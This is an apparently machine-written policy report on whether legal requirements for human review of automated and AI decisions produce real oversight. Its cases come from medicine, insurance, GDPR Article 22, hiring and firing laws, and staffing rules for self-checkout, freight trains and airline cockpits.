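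Long use of AI may also weaken the skills doctors need to oversee it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% afterward. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will still be as good when the AI fails.

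### Eye tests and prescriptions without a doctor

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized an AI system, then called IDx-DR, to check people with diabetes for eye damage in ordinary clinics. A staff member takes the pictures, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. In the main trial, it correctly identified 87% of patients with significant damage and 91% of those without it.

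Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have significant damage. The system would refer 87 of them along with about 81 healthy people, so a specialist would see 168 patients instead of 1,000. The specialist would correct the false alarms, but nobody would recheck the 13 patients the system missed. Likewise, nobody rechecks mammograms that an AI clears by itself.

Many of those patients might otherwise have had no test. In a trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went for an examination. When patients are unlikely to see a specialist, requiring one can leave more disease undiagnosed than the AI would miss.

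Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. This makes sense because a family doctor who can't read the eye images can't catch a wrong result. Medicare also has a billing code for eye tests that a machine interprets, so a clinic can get paid without a doctor's signature.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it let a startup called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the AI is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Under the launch plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI can handle that class by itself.

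A review of 250 renewals will reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the doctors find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. Renewing a drug a patient already takes is fairly safe on average, but a few patients will have developed a kidney problem or started another drug that makes the renewal dangerous. Reviewers could learn more from a smaller number of these cases than from hundreds of routine ones. They could also keep checking a random sample after the first 250.

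### 1.2 seconds per denial

Health insurers employ doctors to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022 with help from software that matched tests to approved conditions. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost the insurer nearly $1.5 million more in doctors' time.

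Cigna said that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still end up with the bill. The patients' own doctors had no part in the decision, and an insurer that refuses a valid claim saves money unless the patient appeals. State rules already required a doctor to make such decisions, so the signature benefit was high, while the expected cost of an error was low.

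Several states have since passed laws about AI in these decisions. California's law, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. Both laws require more than a signature, but neither sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to check how often their doctors disagree with the software.

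Medicare has started using AI for such decisions itself. A six-year test that began in six states in January 2026 requires advance approval for certain services and uses AI to assess the requests, according to the ACR's *State Legislative Bills Report*. A clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. But the companies that run the test earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn less when a clinician approves a request that the software recommended refusing.

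There appears to be no published study of whether the state laws changed how often insurers deny claims or reverse their decisions. Existing reversal figures are hard to interpret. According to KFF, a health policy research group, patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and insurers at least partly overturned about 82% of the appealed refusals. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower, but it could also be high if sick patients give up on good claims.

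State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, though these employers often hire the same insurers that sell state-regulated plans to process the claims. Researchers may therefore be able to use insurers' existing records to compare how denials changed in California after January 2025 for these workers and for people in state-regulated plans. Independent doctors would also need to re-examine a random sample of denials, because a fall in the denial rate could mean either better review or more payments for treatment that patients didn't need.

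## Do laws that require a human in the decision produce real review?

Laws that require a human in the decision produce real review only some of the time, and much depends on their wording. Some laws restrict a decision only if no human takes part in it, so a firm may be able to avoid them by adding a person. Others require a person to make the decision or to confirm what the software recommends. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to assign competent people to oversee them.

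| Law | When it applies | What it requires | What a token reviewer might do for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No human takes a real part in a significant decision | A legal ground for automating, usually with a right to human review | Take the decision outside the article |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A score outweighs everything else in hiring or promotion | A yearly bias audit and a notice to applicants | Remove the need for an audit |
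| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The use is high-risk, as in hiring or credit | A system that people can oversee, and competent overseers | Little, because the duties still apply |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies mainly on software to discipline or fire someone | A human who corroborates the decision | Possibly satisfy the law |

### A cheap way out of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law allows it. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

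For an online lender that rejects applications by software, the right to human review might be fairly cheap to provide. If 5% of rejected applicants ask for a review, and each review takes ten minutes of a €30-an-hour employee's time, the cost is €0.25 per rejection. Having the same employee spend ten seconds approving each rejection would cost only about €0.08. If those ten seconds took the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the lender would save money by having an employee approve every rejection this way instead of offering real reviews.

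The researcher Ben Wagner named this arrangement "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). European data protection regulators had already tried to prevent it with their 2018 guidelines, which say that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The lender's ten-second approvals therefore carry a legal risk, but only if someone discovers how short the reviews are.

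### Uber's drivers

Uber removed drivers from Britain and Portugal from its app for suspected fraud, and they sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber answered that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, so Article 22 of the GDPR didn't protect the drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

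On that reasoning, a firm needs evidence of what its reviewers looked at and what they could change. Real review becomes more valuable to the firm because it would struggle to produce that evidence for a ten-second approval. But the drivers had to sue, lose and appeal before anyone examined the review closely, and few people will do that over a rejected loan.

A regulator can act on workers' behalf, although the largest case so far involved no human reviewers. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The decisions were fully automated, with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. PPC Land, a trade news site,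 reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022.

At €20 an hour, the fine would have paid for more than 4,000 full-time reviewers for five years. The case didn't require the authority to decide how much human involvement is enough, so the fine gives firms a very strong reason to involve a person but a weaker one to let that person decide. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). How long those people spend on each case and how often they side with the driver would be much better evidence of real review than their presence.

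Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI training, adds that a firm can't pass this duty to its software supplier by contract. Article 22 applies to whoever makes the decision about the person. A supplier can document how well the software works, but not that anyone at the firm looked at the result.

The supplier of a score sometimes has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR too. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold scores to banks and argued that the banks made the lending decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies to the agency if a bank clerk nearly always follows the score, but it might not if the clerk really weighs other evidence.

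### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. It doesn't require a human reviewer. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

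A retailer whose recruiter approves three hundred rejections before lunch could say that the recruiter weighs the score alongside each résumé, and then decide for itself that it needs no audit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't tell an employer with careful recruiters from one that ignored the law.

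New York's State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group, according to AI Audits USA, a website about AI audits.

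New York excuses employers from the audit when a human has enough influence over the decision, but that influence is also a poor substitute for an audit. An audit compares selection rates across thousands of applicants, so it can find the kind of bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, which a recruiter can't see in one batch of résumés.

### What the AI Act asks for, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

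A firm can't avoid these duties just by having a person sign off on decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never systems that profile people, so a tool that scores job applicants stays high-risk even if a person approves the rejections. A firm might still comply badly, for example by giving a competent, trained clerk the authority to stop any report but requiring the clerk to clear 60 an hour. A court may have to decide whether "support" includes enough time to read them.

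Errors are also harder to define than in medicine, where a biopsy can show who was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A developer might report that its hiring tool passes a statistical fairness test, while a recruiter notices that it marks people down for parental leave. The recruiter couldn't rely on the developer's test and would have to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context. A court would then struggle to tell whether a recruiter who agreed with the tool had trusted it too much or made a defensible judgment.

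None of this has been tested in practice yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment and credit assessment, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A July amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. A notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

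Companies have another year to decide who their overseers will be. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the requirement to have one. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A reviewer with a quota may also be tempted to hand the review to AI, and a firm that only counts approvals wouldn't notice.

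### California lets the reviewer use the machine's data

California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers discipline and firing, but not hiring. An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system, and one that "primarily relies" on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. As written, the law gives the reviewer a veto, because the employer can't use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

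According to a committee analysis published by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 947 required "an independent investigation" and supporting information such as personnel files or witness interviews. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, lets the reviewer use those sources or the data "used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system).

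Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer whose scanner sat idle for 50 minutes. A supervisor who opens the scanner log will find 50 idle minutes and can confirm the system's output. The log won't show that a conveyor had jammed or that another manager had sent the packer to help elsewhere. Checking the same data can catch a calculation error or a mix-up between two employees, but to learn whether there was a good reason for the idle time, someone has to ask the packer.

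According to SmarterArticles, a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that the company's system automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. The Baltimore warehouse in question, which had about 2,500 full-time workers, fired about 300 for inefficiency in a little over a year. Supervisors evidently had a right to override on paper, but it is impossible to judge how much difference that made without knowing how often they used it.

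The penalty under SB 947 is $500 per violation. For a manager paid $50 an hour, a proper investigation that takes two hours costs $100, while six minutes with the scanner log costs $5. Even if the log check broke the law, the penalty alone would justify spending the extra $95 only if the longer investigation lowered the chance of a fine by at least 19 percentage points. Employers have other reasons to investigate, since a wrongful firing can lead to a lawsuit under other laws and a good packer costs money to replace, but those reasons may be weak for jobs with high turnover.

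Workers can't sue under SB 947 itself; only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. A bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers dropped a provision that would have let workers seek damages. They also dropped coverage of "deactivation" decisions, which remove a worker from an app.

That edit left behind wording that could cause trouble. The law makes the employer prove either that it didn't rely primarily on software or that it complied, which is valuable because the employer holds the records. But this rule applies only once someone shows that a system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and an employer could argue that an ordinary firing is neither. A court would probably read the clause to cover firings, because the same sentence later mentions termination, but somebody will have to litigate it.

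The law also gives employers a reason to play down the software's role. An employer must corroborate the decision and give the worker a written notice if it says it relied "primarily" on the system, but not if it treats the score as one factor among several. The burden of proof helps counter this if the Commissioner has enough staff to question employers.

### When people override the software

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms. Much of the evidence came from criminal courts and laboratory experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one experiment in which a risk score didn't make people's decisions more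 accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk tool, but gradually returned to their earlier patterns.

Overrides can also do harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that gives every judge the final word covers both groups, so the average result depends on how often each group overrides the algorithm.

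*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service that found a similar problem among professionals who hire and lend. In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

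About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as the second group followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favored women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women.

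The professionals also overrode the AI often. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. A high override rate can show that reviewers have the power to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't show that they use that power well. Most of these reviewers would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and a preference for applicants of a particular gender or nationality partly guided their overrides.

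That comparison probably makes the AI look better than it would in practice. The models had learned from the same 528 people the professionals were judging, and the researchers didn't test the models on a separate group, whereas a real lender's software has to predict the behavior of people it hasn't seen. The participants also had only six facts about each applicant, and the generic AI had all six, so they had little chance to contribute anything new. This makes the experiment a fair test of a reviewer who sees only the system's own data, as SB 947 permits, but a harsh test of a loan officer who can phone the applicant.

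In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override. Article 14 gives reviewers the power to override an AI system's output, but they may not use it if they think their employer wants them to accept the output.

### Cases where the people helped

Data from public benefits are scarce, but some come from Michigan, which used a computer system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the cases and determined that 85% of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which a person had played some part.

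If the two groups of cases were similar, human involvement roughly halved the rate of false accusations, but the rate was still very high. The groups may have differed, because the agency didn't assign cases to people at random. Either way, the second group would have satisfied a law that required only that a human take part.

Hiring data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, the recruiters put 15 to 25 candidates on a contact list. An AI gives them a list of 100 suggestions, which they can look through or skip before searching the database themselves. The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. The table shows how many women the recruiters or the AI chose for every 100 men, adjusted for how many of each were in the database.

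| Who chose the candidates | Women per 100 men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, if nobody had reviewed them | 70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all their choices | 85 |
| The same recruiters, choices from the AI's list | 79 |
| The same recruiters, choices from their own later searches | 88 |

The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the gap between 81 and 85 may reflect the kind of job. The comparison within the jobs where they used the list is more reliable. In those jobs, the AI's top picks would have included 71 women per 100 men, and the recruiters' choices from the same list included 79.

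They did this without seeing names, photos or gender, which Jobindex hides. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from a time when recruiters could see names and photos. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the figures don't show who was right for the job. A ratio closer to 100 is fairer only if the men and women in the database were equally suitable.

Unlike the Commission's participants, these recruiters could search outside the AI's list. Their own searches produced the most balanced choices, and their job went beyond approving what the AI offered.

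The best field evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and can't investigate every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in one county, where teams of social workers decide which reports to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to look at the score, but did so in at least 73% of decisions.

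Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Black children with low scores also faced fewer investigations. The teams didn't simply send investigators to the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that they spent less effort looking up a family's history, which the score summarized, and more considering what had changed and what the caller had just reported. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases.

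The trial shows that giving people an algorithm improved their decisions, but evaluating a law that requires a human reviewer means comparing an algorithm used with people to an algorithm used alone. The county couldn't legally or practically let the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. That estimate depends on assumptions about families nobody investigated, so it is weaker evidence than the 21%.

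Still, the conditions for human review were nearly ideal. The teams heard about the current allegation, which the score left out because it used only past records. About five people discussed each case, so one worker's habit of agreeing with the computer mattered less. The teams also knew what went into the score. A supervisor reviewing a scanner log alone has none of these advantages, but that also counts as human review.

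### A person to complain to

People may want a human reviewer for reasons besides catching errors. A person who loses a job may want to tell someone what happened, hear a reason and ask for another decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) makes a broader case for a right to contest AI decisions. On this view, the right to human review resembles the right to a hearing, which has value even if hearings usually confirm the original decision.

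The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't support nominal sign-off, because somebody who approves a firing in ten seconds hasn't listened to anyone. SB 947 offers part of what the argument's defenders want. It requires the notice to name a human contact and lets the worker ask for a description of the data, but it doesn't give the worker a right to a new decision. Article 22 lets people contest some automated decisions, but a firm doesn't have to offer this if using a token reviewer puts the decision outside the article's scope.

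Appeals may also catch errors more cheaply than defenders usually claim, because the person affected often knows what went wrong. In the background-report example, five of every 1,000 reports contain a serious mistake. Suppose 40% of the people with a wrong report complain, along with 1% of everyone else. The company then reviews about 12 reports, which costs $24 if each takes a clerk six minutes at $20 an hour. If the clerk confirms 70% of the mistakes in those reports, that's about $17 per mistake caught. Reviewing all 1,000 would catch more than twice as many mistakes but cost about $570 for each.

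But an appeal can come too late, after the apartment has gone to someone else, and it doesn't help people who never learn that software was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that it is unclear why opaque systems produce the results they do. Both problems weaken the right to an effective remedy. If 10% of the people with a wrong report complained instead of 40%, the company would catch about one mistake in 14.

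Britain depends more on such complaints than it used to. A 2025 law lets firms automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond and give them a human review on request. The law counts a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder than under the original wording for firms to avoid these safeguards by adding a token reviewer. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch still told the committee that the change, together with the government's commercial outlook, had "decimated" people's protections against automated decisions, according to Computer Weekly.

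The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also objects that developers can pass too much liability to deployers who are less able to prevent harm, and wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent it. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

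## Do staffing rules and union agreements protect oversight or only jobs?

A staffing rule protects oversight if the person it requires is there to catch a specific kind of failure, has the means to catch it and has a record of catching it. Otherwise, the rule may protect only a job. The table applies this test to three jobs that the law requires in at least some places.

| Required person | Failure to catch | Means to catch it | Record of catching it |
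|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout attendant | Unscanned items, false alarms | Good, with few machines and no other duties | Easy to keep, but rarely public |
| Freight-train conductor | The engineer's mistakes, runaway cars, blocked crossings | Good near the locomotive, poor at the far end of a long train | Mostly individual stories |
| Second airline pilot | A colleague's mistake or sudden illness | Full training and a full set of controls | Many investigated incidents |

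Without a record of what the person caught, a regulator can't tell whether the post is useful, because the person may have caught problems that nobody wrote down.

### One attendant for three machines

In September 2025, Long Beach, California, began requiring one employee for every three self-checkout stations in larger grocery stores and drugstores. Many such stations use cameras and AI to flag items a shopper hasn't scanned, and an attendant decides whether the cause is theft, a mistake or a false alarm. The city council had first considered one employee for every two stations, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow-Up* (2025).

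Besides setting a ratio, the ordinance requires stores to open a staffed lane before any self-checkout station, limit self-checkout to 15 items and keep locked goods out of it, the news outlet LAist explains. Attendants can't have other tasks that interfere with watching the machines, according to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025). Customers and employees can sue over violations. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000, so a ten-day violation costs $5,500 per employee.

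The ratio alone shouldn't make self-checkout unprofitable in a busy store. Suppose six machines serve 90 customers an hour and each employee costs $22 an hour. One attendant costs 24 cents per customer, and the two that the ordinance requires cost 49 cents. A cashier who serves 25 customers an hour costs 88 cents per customer.

Yet most stores turned the machines off. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, describes an August 2026 city memo based on a survey of 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten said they had closed self-checkout completely, and the others had restricted it. Their biggest complaint was the complexity of the rules. Individually counted produce and bottle deposits can push a small purchase over the 15-item limit, and locked goods kept pulling staff to the registers. They also worried about lawsuits. The other requirements may therefore have done more than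 the staffing ratio to make stores close the machines, although the retailers had a reason to complain loudly because the city could still amend the ordinance.

The case for the ordinance rested largely on theft. Kiosk Marketplace's *Long Beach mandates staffing for self-checkout stations* (2025) cites a 16% rise in petty theft, but that figure doesn't show how much of the theft happened at self-checkout. In any case, a store pays for its own stolen goods, so unlike the background-report company, it already has a good reason to hire an attendant who would save more than they cost.

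Preventing harm to other people is a better justification. Thieves may threaten employees, and a false alarm may lead to a shopper being unfairly accused. Union representatives told the city that the law had made stores safer, lightened their members' workload and improved service. The city could check the safety claim by comparing its assaults and thefts before and after September 2025 with those in nearby cities.

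When a store closes its self-checkout machines, it eliminates the attendant's job, and a cashier scans everything. That may prevent more theft than any attendant could. But retailers reported longer lines, and some said the rules would affect whether they opened more stores in the city.

In June 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to adopt a staffing ratio for self-checkout, in a law that takes effect in 2027 (Moran, 2026, *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*). Grocery stores will need one staffed cashier lane for every three self-checkout lanes (News Radio 920, 2026, *Governor Signs Restrictions On Self-Service Checkout Stations Act*). A cashier who is serving customers can't watch the machines, so this ratio protects cashiers' jobs and gives shoppers a choice but adds little oversight. The law does much more for oversight by limiting what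 other work a self-checkout monitor may have to do.

The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that represents grocery workers, has promoted these rules. The law firm Littler reports that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana have followed Long Beach, and that in 2019 Oregon's main labor federation proposed a cap of two self-checkout machines per grocery store. That measure, which never reached the ballot, was openly meant to stop stores from relying on machines instead of employees. Costa Mesa's council will review its ordinance in 2027, according to the city's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*. The council could ask stores how many alarms there were, how attendants resolved them and how many thefts they missed. The answers would supply the record that the third part of the test requires.

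### Two people on a freight train

Since June 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required most American trains to have at least two crew members. The engineer drives, while the conductor leads the crew, tracks the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Smaller railroads can keep established one-person operations, or start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety rules. The largest railroads need approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

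The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1 on August 11, 2026. Its opinion in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) sets out both sides' evidence in detail.

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applying for and keeping exceptions. It left out the conductors' pay because the large railroads already use two people on their main lines. The railroads replied that the biggest cost was the money they could have saved by moving to one-person crews. The majority found no good evidence for this and noted that the rule lets a railroad use one person if it can show that this is safe enough. In dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch argued that the FRA should have counted labor costs.

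Nobody has good data on whether one-person crews have more accidents. Regulators became interested after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, killing 47 people. The engineer had parked it on a slope with too few hand brakes set. A second person might have noticed, but in 2019 the FRA concluded that the cause was a failure to follow rules, not crew size, and it dropped an earlier version of the crew rule that year. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that a study commissioned by the railroads had found no concrete evidence that two people were safer.

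When the FRA changed its mind, it cited longer trains and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. The rise in accidents is weak support for the rule. Most trains had two-person crews throughout those years, so the rise can't show that one-person crews are dangerous. It may even suggest that a second person catches fewer mistakes than people assume.

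The evidence about what conductors do is more persuasive. Many locomotives have a system that can stop a train before a collision or a derailment caused by speeding, but the FRA listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system doesn't. Conductors can set hand brakes, help clear a blocked crossing for an ambulance, and tell firefighters what the train is carrying. One former engineer testified that when the horn and bell failed to move a young child off the track, the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child. The engineer believed this had saved the child's life.

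Machines can take over some of these tasks. The FRA said its rule could prevent accidents in which a lone crew member becomes unresponsive. But the rule also requires one-person trains to have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops moving the controls. The alerter would stop the train without a conductor, though a conductor could still give first aid.

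A conductor's usefulness also depends on where they are. Some freight trains are nearly three miles long, so a conductor walking at three miles an hour needs about an hour to reach the last car. Union Pacific has proposed basing some conductors in trucks that drive alongside the track. They might reach a broken coupling sooner but couldn't notice that the engineer had misread a signal. A rule that sets how many people must be in the locomotive decides between these benefits without measuring either.

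Better records would help supply the evidence that the rule lacks. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that accident reports include the number of people in the controlling cab, because the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) form recorded only the number on the train. Railroads that win approval for one-person crews must report safety data every year, so those reports could also provide evidence if the FRA approves any.

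Rail unions and sixteen states supported the rule in court, and the Chamber of Commerce backed the railroads. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have been running safely and that no substantial data support the requirement. BLET, the engineers' union, welcomes the ruling but wants permanent protection for both crew positions. SMART-TD's *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum* explains that the largest rail union prefers a law passed by Congress because an agency can reverse its own rule.

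In May 2026, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes a two-person crew requirement, to a large transportation bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President Trump supported the Act while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that railroads expect the Act to cost billions, though that figure covers all of its provisions. If Congress left out an approval process like the FRA's, railroads would have to keep the conductor even after proving that a smaller crew was safer.

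### Two pilots in the cockpit

American and European rules require at least two pilots on passenger jets. Long flights often carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Airbus and Dassault have worked on a system called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. This could let airlines make some long flights with only two pilots.

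In 2025, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that, with today's cockpits, letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests couldn't be shown to be as safe as current practice. The pilot at the controls might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would be there to catch a mistake. The resting pilot would need time to wake up and understand the problem. EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could first be proven with two pilots on duty.

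A Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 showed one of the risks of leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit. The first officer lost consciousness while the captain was using the toilet, and the autopilot flew the aircraft for about ten minutes before the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid. The captain was supposed to take over if the first officer was incapacitated, but could not do so from outside the cockpit. In 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

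The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that between 2010 and 2014, a pilot became incapacitated on about one in 34,000 flights by larger airliners. With one pilot instead of two, the rate would be roughly one in 68,000. Suppose a second pilot costs $400 for a two-hour flight and a crash does $2 billion of harm. The second pilot is then worth the cost on these grounds alone if at least one in 74 incapacitations of a lone pilot would cause a crash. Many of the Australian cases were stomach upsets, but with no backup, the share that would end in a crash could easily be higher than one in 74.

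An automatic landing system would change the result. Garmin has sold one for small aircraft since 2020, which a passenger can start by pressing a button. If a version for airliners landed safely 99% of the time, a lone pilot's incapacitation would lead to a crash in only one case in 100, and a second pilot would no longer be worth the cost as protection against illness. The second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes, which are far more common, so a regulator would need evidence that software could catch them as well. That evidence is easier to collect for airliners than for trains because airlines report and investigate incidents in detail.

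Pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic have campaigned against flying with one pilot. They want to protect jobs, but they also have an unusually strong interest in real oversight because, unlike the background-report clerk, a pilot who misses an error may die from it.

### Posts that outlived their purpose

Unions have also defended crew members with much less to do. Boeing designed the 737, introduced in the 1960s, for two pilots, but the American pilots' union wanted three, and United Airlines flew it with a third crew member for years. In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that the new generation of airliners didn't need a third person for safety, and airlines gradually stopped using one. Flying became much safer over the following decades, mostly because of better aircraft and training. But the change at least shows that airlines could remove a trained person from the cockpit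 without making flying more dangerous.

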